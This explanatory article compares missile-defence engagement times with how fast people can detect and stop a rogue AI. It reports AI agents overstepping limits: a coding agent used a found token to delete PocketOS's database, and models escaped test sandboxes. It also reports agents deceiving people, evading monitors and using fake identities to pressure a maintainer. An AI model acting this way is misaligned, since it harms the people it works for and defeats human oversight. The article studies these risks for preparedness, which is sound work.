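# Do rogue AI threats unfold in seconds, and do they require an automatic response?

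## Why do missile defences act without waiting for a person?

Point defence means short-range weapons that shoot down missiles, rockets or drones about to hit the place they protect, usually a ship or a military base. Many of these weapons can find a target and fire at it without a person approving the shot. Navies and armies accept this because a missile that is already close leaves only seconds to respond. Some people who think about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) reason the same way about an AI system that has escaped its owners' control. They argue that it would act so much faster than people that only an automatic defence could stop it.

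The missile case needs a close look before anyone relies on the comparison with rogue AI. The time available to respond follows from simple geometry, navies have used automatic guns for decades, and there is a well-documented missile attack on a ship whose gun was not in automatic mode.

### How much time a missile leaves

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a ship cannot see a low-flying missile until it rises above the horizon. From a height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*, the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2*Rh*). The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, which lets them reach a little further, and engineers allow for this by doing the sum with an Earth a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km in radius. With *h* in metres, the distance then comes to 4.12√*h* kilometres. The missile's own height adds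 to the range in the same way, which gives:

radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

A radar antenna 20 m above the water can detect a missile skimming the sea at 5 m from about 28 km away. Sound travels at roughly 340 m a second at sea level, so a missile at Mach 0.9 covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one at Mach 2.5 in about 32 seconds.

A gun can hit a missile only near the end of that flight. The standard example is the American navy's Phalanx, a six-barrelled gun with its own radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* reported in 1987 that it fired 3,000 rounds a minute at anything that came within about a mile of the ship. A missile covers the last 1.5 km in very little time.

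| Missile speed | Horizon to ship (28 km) | Last 1.5 km | Rounds fired over the last 1.5 km, at 3,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.9 | about 90 seconds | about 5 seconds | about 245 |
| Mach 2.5 | about 32 seconds | about 2 seconds | about 90 |

The engagement window is the time in which a defender can detect an incoming weapon and still stop it. The figures above are upper limits on it, because a radar needs several looks to tell a small echo from the clutter of waves, and a missile flying at 2 m instead of 5 m comes over the horizon about 3 km closer to the ship. The defender must also stop the missile well before impact, since one that breaks up a few hundred metres from the hull can still shower the ship with burning wreckage. A taller mast gives only limited help because the range grows with the square root of the antenna's height. Raising the antenna from 20 m to 40 m adds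 about 25 seconds against the slow missile and 9 against the fast one.

The geometry alone does not rule out a human decision. Suppose an officer needs ten seconds to look at a radar track, judge it hostile and press a button. If the radar picks up a single subsonic missile right at the horizon, the officer has more than a minute to spare. But the officer may run out of time if the radar picks the missile up late or several missiles arrive together. If eight subsonic missiles cross the horizon at once, one officer has about eleven seconds for each, or about four if they are supersonic. A gun meant to catch what the other defences missed will often face these conditions.

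### What the gun does and what people do

In automatic mode, Phalanx carries out the whole engagement by itself. According to the U.S. Navy, it detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, then assesses the kill, and is the only close-in weapon in service that does all of this autonomously. FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* lists slightly more steps, ending with "cease fire". Phalanx does this work from a single mounting, while many other weapons of the type divide it among separate systems, as NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* explains.

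In outline, a search radar sweeps the surroundings and picks up an echo. The computer works out the object's speed and course and compares them with limits that people have set. This rules out most things in the sky, because they are too slow, heading away or on a path that will miss the ship. If the object fits the limits, a second radar locks on and the gun swings round. A 20-millimetre round takes more than a second to fly 1.5 km, and in one second the missile moves 300 m or 850 m, depending on its speed, so the gun fires at the point where the missile should be when the round arrives. The radar tracks both the outgoing rounds and the missile, and the computer measures the gap between them and adjusts the aim to close it. When the missile breaks up or turns away, the gun stops firing and the system goes back to searching.

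Waiting for a person to approve the shot in the last 1.5 km would use up most of the five seconds, or all of the two seconds. The delay would affect aim correction most, because a burst that starts late has fewer chances to move onto the target.

Yet a crew can also keep the same gun from firing until a person decides. RTX, its manufacturer, says in *Last line of defense* that the current version has control stations where operators can track and identify targets by eye before engaging them. That makes sense against a helicopter or a speedboat, which is slow and might be civilian. Crews need automatic fire for fast targets, and they can switch modes as the threat changes.

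The only tasks left to people in automatic mode are to turn it on, set the limits, and abort. Military writers call this arrangement "human on the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, distinguishes three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the operator can watch and halt the weapon. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention.

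Nobody can watch a two-second engagement, decide that the gun has picked the wrong target, and stop it in time. The operator can only keep it from firing at the next thing. So people exercise most of their control earlier, when they choose to switch the mode on at a particular place and time, with particular limits. A commentary in War on the Rocks makes this point about weapons in general. It argues for dropping the language of "loops" altogether, because the term suggests continuous supervision that even ordinary weapons don't have, and says the judgement that matters is the decision to authorise force before the weapon is used. That seems right about Phalanx, but it makes the earlier decision more important, and officers can get it wrong by switching the mode on when they shouldn't or leaving it off when it's needed.

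### A gun that was not in automatic mode

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. They killed 37 sailors and wounded 21, according to *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019). Iraq was at war with Iran but not with the United States, and the pilot apparently mistook the ship for an Iranian one.

The crew had plenty of warning that an aircraft was there. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the ship's radar began tracking the jet at 70 nautical miles (130 km). At 27 nautical miles, the crew noticed that the jet had turned on its own radar and judged that the radar was searching rather than aiming. About three minutes later, when the jet was some 12 nautical miles away, they sent a first radio warning. They sent a second 37 seconds after that.

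By then it was too late, because both missiles were already in flight. Naval Gazing (2025), a naval history site, puts the first launch at 22 nautical miles and the second a minute later at 15, moments before the first radio message. Fifteen nautical miles is 28 km, the same as the radar horizon in the example above. An Exocet flies at a little over Mach 0.9, so the crew had about a minute and a half before the second missile arrived and less than that before the first. In the 37 seconds between the two radio calls, each missile flew 11 km.

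According to the U.S. Naval Institute's minute-by-minute account, an officer saw the jet change course at 21:07 and called for the captain, whom nobody could find. At about 21:08 a technician heard the jet's radar lock on to the ship for seven to ten seconds. Around the time of the second radio warning, the crew put the Phalanx in "standby mode", which Naval Gazing explains as warming it up. A lookout saw a missile coming and reported it, but the officer directing the fight never got the report.

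The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). He also said that he could not switch it to automatic in time. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended him, arguing that his orders were to avoid diplomatic incidents, that friendly aircraft were common in the area, and that leaving the gun on automatic there would have been a dereliction of duty.

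The attack on the *Stark* does not prove that automatic mode would have saved the ship, because a gun in automatic mode must still be able to point at the missile. The ship never turned to a position from which the Phalanx could fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The Navy's formal investigation, which Time summarised, described a "cascade of failures", with key officers away from the bridge and nobody manning systems that could have defended the ship. A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and another officer, but both received reprimands instead and left the service.

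While the jet closed from 130 km to 41 km, the crew had minutes to decide whether to call the captain, turn the ship or switch the gun to automatic. Once the missiles were in the air, there was too little time left to make those decisions.

Brindel's worry about automatic mode was reasonable. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff (radar-reflecting strips used to decoy missiles). The Phalanx fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

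In a more recent engagement, in the Red Sea on 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile that Houthi forces had launched from Yemen. US officials told CNN that the missile had come within about a mile of the ship. A subsonic missile covers that distance in about five seconds. Destroyers in the area had mostly stopped such missiles much further out with interceptors, which gives a crew more time to think. By January 2024, crews on American warships off Yemen also already knew that an attack was likely.

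### The American rule

The US Department of Defense has written this kind of defence into policy in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets by themselves. It requires an extra review for most of them, in which three of the department's most senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before it goes into service.

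Point defence is exempt from that review. The exemption covers "operator-supervised" weapons that engage "materiel targets" in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on an installation with personnel, or on a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard. "Time-critical" describes the single fast missile, and "saturation" describes the eight missiles, which would each leave time for a decision if they came alone but don't when they come together. "Materiel" means objects, so the weapon may select a rocket as a target but not a person. The U.S. Department of Defense has since replaced an older version of the text, which had much the same effect because it barred the selection of humans as targets, and which allowed only for defence from aboard the ship or vehicle itself. The 2023 wording adds "networked" defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere other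 than the place it protects.

When a weapon is exempt from the senior review, developers must still test it in realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

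Even well-placed people have misread this policy. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that a human had to authorise each engagement at some point in the decision cycle. The policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to authorise each engagement. The Congressional Research Service reads the phrase as broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used, which is compatible with no one intervening during the engagement itself.

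The directive does not apply to autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so it would not cover an automatic system that cut off a misbehaving AI by closing network connections or revoking passwords. The American rule on point defence is therefore at most an analogy for such a system.

As of March 2026, the directive had last been revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never been on a fixed cycle before. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the haste. His letter, Gallego (2026), asks what the department will do if a revision shortens testing or limits operators' ability to exercise judgement.

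He also warned that a foreign adversary might deliberately trigger friendly-fire incidents by manipulating systems the military had fielded in a hurry (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so anyone relying on the exact wording will need to check whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text.

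### Why automation works here

Missile defences fire automatically because they need to act quickly, but automatic fire is tolerable only if three other conditions also hold.

A computer can recognise an anti-ship missile from a few measurements, because very little else flies just above the waves, at several hundred metres a second, straight at a warship. The test sometimes fails, as in 1991, when an automatic gun on the USS *Jarrett* fired at decoy chaff and hit the USS *Missouri*. It is less reliable where friendly aircraft fly low.

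Phalanx fires only at targets that come within about a mile of the ship, and it stops when the target is gone, which limits what it can fire at by mistake. A mistake can still cause harm beyond that range, because rounds that miss fly on for several kilometres.

Also, a person has already judged an attack likely. That judgement was missing on the *Stark*. Brindel had the gun and briefly faced the threat, but he took the aircraft around him to be harmless and had set the gun accordingly.

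### From missiles to a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people in charge of it and pursues ends they did not authorise. Most of the systems at issue are agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools. An agent issues a command, reads the result and issues the next, so it takes actions as well as answering questions. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who holds the weights can run a copy.

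Definitions of "loss of control" vary across the wider literature. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared them and found that some leave open the possibility of regaining control while others imply there is no clear way back. They instead propose a scale that runs from deviations people can contain fairly easily, through great damage they can contain only with difficulty, to permanent catastrophe. A scale is more useful than a single threshold for questions of timing, because it allows for somebody stepping in along the way.

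A rogue AI threat can be divided into five stages. A given case might skip some or take them in another order.

| Stage | What happens | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in and damage | An agent gets into computer systems and steals, alters or destroys what is there | The data is gone, or public |
| Copying the weights | The model's weights leave the systems meant to hold them (exfiltration) | A complete copy is somewhere its owners cannot reach |
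| Gaining computing power | The AI obtains machines to run on | It has machines that nobody can find or switch off |
| Multiplying | More and more copies run without human knowledge or permission (a rogue deployment) | Copies start faster than people can shut them down |
| Large-scale attack | The AI uses its position to harm many people | The harm has happened |

The same test applies to each stage. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of the threat to harm that nobody can undo. The response time is what people need to notice the sign, understand it, decide, and carry out the decision. A person can decide only if:

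time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

When a person can't respond in time, people have to approve an action in advance and have a machine carry it out when set conditions are met. This is called a pre-authorised response, and Phalanx in automatic mode is an example.

Both the time available and the response time can change. An AI that hides its traces shortens the time available without acting any faster, because the first detectable sign comes later. Unread alarms lengthen the response time, much as the lookout's report on the *Stark* did not help an officer who never received it. How long people take to respond to real AI incidents has to be measured.

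A whole stage can take much longer than the speed of an agent's individual actions suggests, and overlooking this is the most common mistake in this area. An agent can issue a command in about a second, but a stage consists of many steps, and some of them depend on things the agent cannot speed up, such as a slow network link or a person who has to answer an email. As an invented example, suppose a stage takes 2,000 commands at one second each, plus 40 hours of waiting. The commands take 33 minutes in total. Making the agent ten times faster cuts that to just over three minutes, but shortens the whole stage only from about 40.6 hours to 40.1.

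A missile's flight is short because no part of it has to wait for anything else. A stage of a rogue AI threat can also be over before anyone notices if it involves no waiting, as when an agent already has permission to delete a database. Analysts have to check each stage separately for whether it involves waiting and how long it takes.

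## How quickly can people notice and stop a misbehaving AI?

The time it takes to stop a misbehaving AI includes the time people need to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. A company that can revoke an agent's passwords in ten seconds therefore gains little if nobody reads the alarm for three days.

How quickly an AI can be stopped also depends on who has to act. An engineer on call for urgent faults can stop a single agent. Managers usually have to decide whether to stop every agent in a company, because doing so also stops ordinary work. If agents have spread to other people's data centres, a government may be the only body with the power to make the owners switch them off.

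### The engineer on call

Google's published guidance for its own engineers gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users depend on and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. At that point, the engineer knows only that an alarm has gone off. They still have to read through what the agent did, which may run to thousands of commands, and rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a software bug or an odd instruction from a colleague.

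The decision to stop an agent takes seconds if written instructions let the engineer do so before investigating. It can take an hour or more if the engineer has to find a manager at three in the morning. Ending a running program is quick, but revoking passwords is slower because the engineer must first find out which ones the agent could have read. With a clear alarm and permission to act, the whole response might take 15 minutes.

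But often there is no alarm. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models and found three incidents in which a model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and nobody was monitoring them in real time. In one incident, a software package that a model had put online stayed up for about an hour and ran on fifteen computers that had nothing to do with the test.

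Reviewing each of those 141,006 runs for ten minutes would take one person about 12 years of full-time work. People can notice such cases promptly only if software first picks out the suspicious runs.

People did better in a case where the agent needed someone's approval. During cyber tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer saw through the attempt and refused the code, as the Institute for Security and Technology also reports. The agent's speed didn't help, because the code couldn't be added until the maintainer approved it.

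### Inside four AI companies

The best evidence on companies comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using for their own work. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored their agents.

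METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to secretly start a small rogue deployment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The agents' strengths and weaknesses explain this. They could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth, and predicting what an opponent would do. Starting a few unauthorised programs mostly takes software skill, but hiding a large deployment takes strategy and stealth, because many machines leave many traces in bills and usage records that investigators can compare.

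METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The upper limit applies once a company is already looking, and METR does not estimate how long an investigation or a shutdown would take. The only estimate for the time before anyone looks comes from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue model and testing the software that monitors its agents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives his view that the company would catch a model trying to do anything substantial "within a few days, or at most weeks". The model could take some small steps before then, but the company could find and reverse most of them afterwards.

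This is one person's judgement about one company, and nobody has measured it. A few days is also a long time for an agent. At one command a second, it could issue about 260,000 commands in three days, though in practice it would spend much of that time waiting.

Detection could also be far quicker than Rein's estimate. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but he planned in private notes. According to METR, monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read those notes. The most capable models at all four companies had to write out long chains of reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitors could read their plans. If a later model could plan without writing anything down, or learned to write misleading plans, companies would lose this advantage and might need the full days or weeks to detect misbehavior.

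METR's assessment may be somewhat favourable to the companies. Any company could withdraw from the pilot without METR announcing it, so one with poor monitoring could easily have avoided being assessed. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. More importantly, the assessment describes the models of early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and companies have released stronger models since.

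### A government that doesn't know who is attacking

Governments have not yet had to deal with a large rogue AI incident, so the evidence comes from exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times in 2025 with different groups. The 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security.

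The story starts after a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. By then the agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

Participants kept asking who was behind the attack, because their response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter China around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly request while mobilising against China.

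The exercise is weak evidence of how long attribution would take, because its designers chose the week, deliberately hid the attacker, and ran sessions of only two hours. A government would know much sooner if an AI company reported that its own agents had escaped. For comparison, after an agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI named the models in a joint statement five days after Hugging Face's first public announcement.

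Participants listed measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for an attack, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. A government that had prepared these measures could begin them while investigators were still trying to identify the attacker.

Carrying out a decision also looked difficult. Participants doubted that the government could shut down only the dangerous machines. They had no list of which infrastructure to disconnect first, and the companies that own it would have to cooperate. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to give the orders. More drastic measures, such as the internet shutdown that RAND has studied separately, would need even more preparation.

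Switching systems off may not end the threat. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which halts the incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. An AI working against its opponents could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again when people restore the network. The initial shutdown might therefore take minutes but the complete response weeks, and hospitals and food suppliers would have to cope in the meantime.

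### Arguing about whether it is an emergency

Officials can also lose time before they start choosing a response. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran exercises in April and June 2025 about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Its report *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the April session, in which participants playing US agencies and foreign governments received ambiguous intelligence about the incident, then signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough in AI. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every case.

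Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly concluded in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that the two exercises showed a real gap in people's knowledge of what losing control of an AI could involve. The Institute has not published response times from the exercises, so they are better evidence of confusion than of how long it lasts.

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with emergency plans. Their main complaint is that governments and companies don't agree on the best warning signs or on when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that companies write down who must alert whom, and practise it regularly. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

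*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used an AI model for large-scale cyberattacks, so the exercises dealt with misuse and not a rogue AI. The officials had no agreed trigger for a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. They also depended on the developer for information about how dangerous the model was.

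China has partly settled these questions in advance. It classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters in its emergency planning, and a national standards committee issued a response guide for generative AI in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the government's AI plan left open questions about who has the authority to act. Officials with a written plan can avoid arguing about who is responsible, though they may still respond slowly.

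### How soon companies must tell the authorities

A government can't respond to an incident until it knows about it, and the law gives companies time to report one. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Fines can reach $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025).

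AI companies can sign a European Union code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's reporting commitment, which act legal discusses in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the deadline for a first report depends on the type of incident.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
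| EU: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU: serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| EU: a person's death | 10 days |
| EU: other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California: other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

These periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so the time it takes to notice adds to the delay. If a company needed two weeks to discover that a model had copied its weights out, and then took the full five days to report it, European regulators would hear about it on day 19. Companies can contact the authorities sooner, and in a real emergency most companies probably would.

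California's definition is also narrower than it looks. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. An unauthorized copy of a model that has not yet hurt anyone might fall outside both clauses, although a warning would be most useful at that stage. Rules like these help regulators learn from incidents, but they are not a reliable way to start an emergency response.

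### The comparison with nuclear warning

People can keep control of a decision even when they have only minutes to make it. The United States leaves the decision to launch nuclear weapons to the president, who might have less than ten minutes to decide after being told of an incoming attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Officers use part of that time to detect the launch, check it and reach the president.

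People can respond quickly to a nuclear launch because they prepare most of the response beforehand. Satellites detect the heat of a launch within about a minute, and ground radars, which work on a different principle, later confirm or contradict them. Officers are on duty at all hours and know whom to call. An aide stays near the president with a set of prepared options, so the president doesn't have to invent a war plan. Military crews rehearse carrying out those options.

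People monitoring nuclear warning systems have caught serious machine errors. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for training appeared on live American warning screens. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found within minutes that nothing was coming. In September 1983, a Soviet computer showed five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning. Petrov was right, but it is not very reassuring that so much depended on one man's guess.

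Much of this preparation would work for AI. A company can keep someone on duty with the authority to stop its agents, prepare a short list of actions, and rehearse them. It can also compare independent records, such as the agents' own logs and the electricity its machines use. Chatham House, a London think tank, makes a related case for international agreements. It argues that improvising entirely would probably be too slow in an AI crisis, and that governments should have options ready.

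A rogue AI incident is harder to recognise than a missile launch. A launch produces a bright plume, the missile follows a predictable path, and rival militaries have watched thousands of test flights. An AI incident may look like a software bug, a human hacker or an employee running a large job. The AI could also change its behaviour if it detects an investigation.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues try to supply the missing signature with seven indicators, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and warning levels from 0 to 5. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology placed that summer's incidents at level 2. But the levels depend largely on how widespread such incidents have become, so they are better suited to tracking a trend over months than to helping a duty officer judge whether a particular alarm is an emergency.

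One difference makes the AI case easier. Nobody can recall a launched ballistic missile, whereas a company can reconnect a data centre that it isolated by mistake. It can therefore act on much weaker evidence. Suppose that stopping the agents needlessly costs *C*, and that failing to stop a real threat costs *L*. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, stopping is worthwhile when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

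If a needless stop costs a company $5 million and a missed threat costs $1 billion (both figures are invented), the company should stop its agents whenever the probability of a real threat is above about 0.5%. An engineer can reach that level of suspicion without fully understanding the incident. The number of false alarms limits this approach, since 200 needless stops would cost as much as one missed threat.

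### Response times with and without preparation

The times below run from the first detectable sign to the first effective action and exclude later clean-up. "Prepared" means an alarm reaches someone on duty who has instructions, authority and a tested way to act. The prepared times for companies and governments are rough judgements, because timed drills for a rogue AI do not seem to be public. The unprepared times include estimates based on Anthropic's review (months), Rein's estimate (days to weeks) and RAND's scenario (a week).

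| Who responds | Prepared | Unprepared | Slowest part when unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer stopping one agent | 15 minutes to an hour | Hours after an alarm, or months without one | Noticing |
| A company stopping a rogue deployment on its own machines | Hours | Days to weeks | Noticing |
| A government containing agents on other people's systems | Hours to a day, for measures that suit any attacker | A week or more | Understanding who is responsible |
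| A president responding to a nuclear launch warning | Under 30 minutes | Probably longer than the missile's flight | Deciding, with no options drawn up |

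## How fast can an AI agent break in and do damage?

A prepared engineer can stop a single agent in 15 minutes to an hour. Whether that is soon enough depends mostly on the access the agent already has. If it has a working password for a database, it can delete the database in seconds. Otherwise it has to find a way into the network, learn what is there and reach something worth stealing or destroying, which takes longer and can fail.

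### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a small American company that makes booking software, mainly for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the company's staging environment, a practice copy of the system where mistakes should do no real harm.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token, which is a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't realise it could also be used to delete data. With a single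 command, the agent deleted the volume in nine seconds, along with the live customer database and the backups stored on it.

Within ten minutes, Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive publicly on X, which compares well with the response times large technology companies expect of their engineers. But the newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

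OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours, but Crane's own figure of "30+ hours" is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The deletion therefore turned out to be reversible, though nobody at PocketOS knew that for three days.

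The nine seconds also do not include the agent's search for a token, which was the first sign of trouble. Crane does not say how long the search took. Monitoring software that reacted to an agent opening an unrelated password file might have had time to block the agent, but a person would almost certainly have been too late.

### What would have prevented the deletion

Once the agent had sent the command, neither a faster engineer nor an automatic system could have saved the database by cutting off the agent, because Railway's computers were already carrying the command out. Any protection had to be in place before the agent sent the command.

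Railway already gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo it, but the same command from a program took effect immediately, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. If the 48 hours had applied to the agent's command, Crane would have noticed the deletion with almost two days left to undo it. Railway has since extended the delay to commands from programs and to the deletion of backups. A delay like this is little trouble, since nobody has to do anything unless something goes wrong. It doesn't help against theft, because the owner can't take back a copy that someone else holds.

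The first remedy Crane lists is a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Typing "DELETE" into a box is not enough, because an agent can do that as easily as a person can. But people who receive dozens of confirmation requests a day tend to approve them without reading them.

Crane writes that every Railway token had full power over the account. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which one to pick. The narrower tokens he describes limit which projects a program can reach, but he mentions no limit on what it can do there, so a token for PocketOS's live project might still have been able to delete the live database. A token that could only edit web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

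With separate backups, PocketOS could have restored recent data the same day. The deletion would still have happened, but it would have been much less serious. Railway did keep "disaster backups" at another site. The agent's command made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer, which helps explain why Crane believed everything was lost.

The agent also had written rules against running destructive commands without being asked, but these did not stop it. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken. The list is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model will write a plausible explanation for almost anything on request. But it does illustrate Crane's point that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems the model uses have to enforce the rules.

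Some people on social media blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to ACS, the Australian computing society. His reply is a reasonable defence and a warning to other companies, because in practice an agent can use any passwords it finds as well as the access its owners have granted.

Nothing suggests that the agent meant to harm PocketOS. It was trying to finish a job and guessed wrongly about what the volume contained. A hostile agent with the same token would have needed no more time to do the same damage, and it would probably have looked for other copies to destroy.

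### How long human intruders take

Security companies have timed thousands of ordinary break-ins, usually starting from the foothold, the moment the intruder first controls one machine or account inside the network. "Breakout time" is how long the intruder then takes to reach a second machine. Another common measure is the time from the foothold until data starts to leave the network.

The security company CrowdStrike reported in its 2026 *Global Threat Report* that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to break out from the first computer they compromised to another during 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began stealing data within four minutes. These figures cover only criminal attacks that CrowdStrike observed, so they omit spies, who often move slowly on purpose, and anyone its software missed.

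Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew on more than 750 cases for its 2026 report. In the fastest quarter of intrusions, attackers stole data within 72 minutes of breaking in, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. Organisations tend to hire such a team after an attack has gone badly, so the sample probably contains too many quick successes and too few attacks that defenders stopped early.

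Google's security firm Mandiant found in its 2026 report that intruders stayed inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone discovered them.

| Time | What it measures | Whose cases |
|---|---|---|
| 27 seconds | Foothold to second machine, fastest case | Criminal intrusions seen by CrowdStrike, 2025 |
| 4 minutes | Foothold to start of data theft, one fast case | The same |
| 29 minutes | Foothold to second machine, average | The same |
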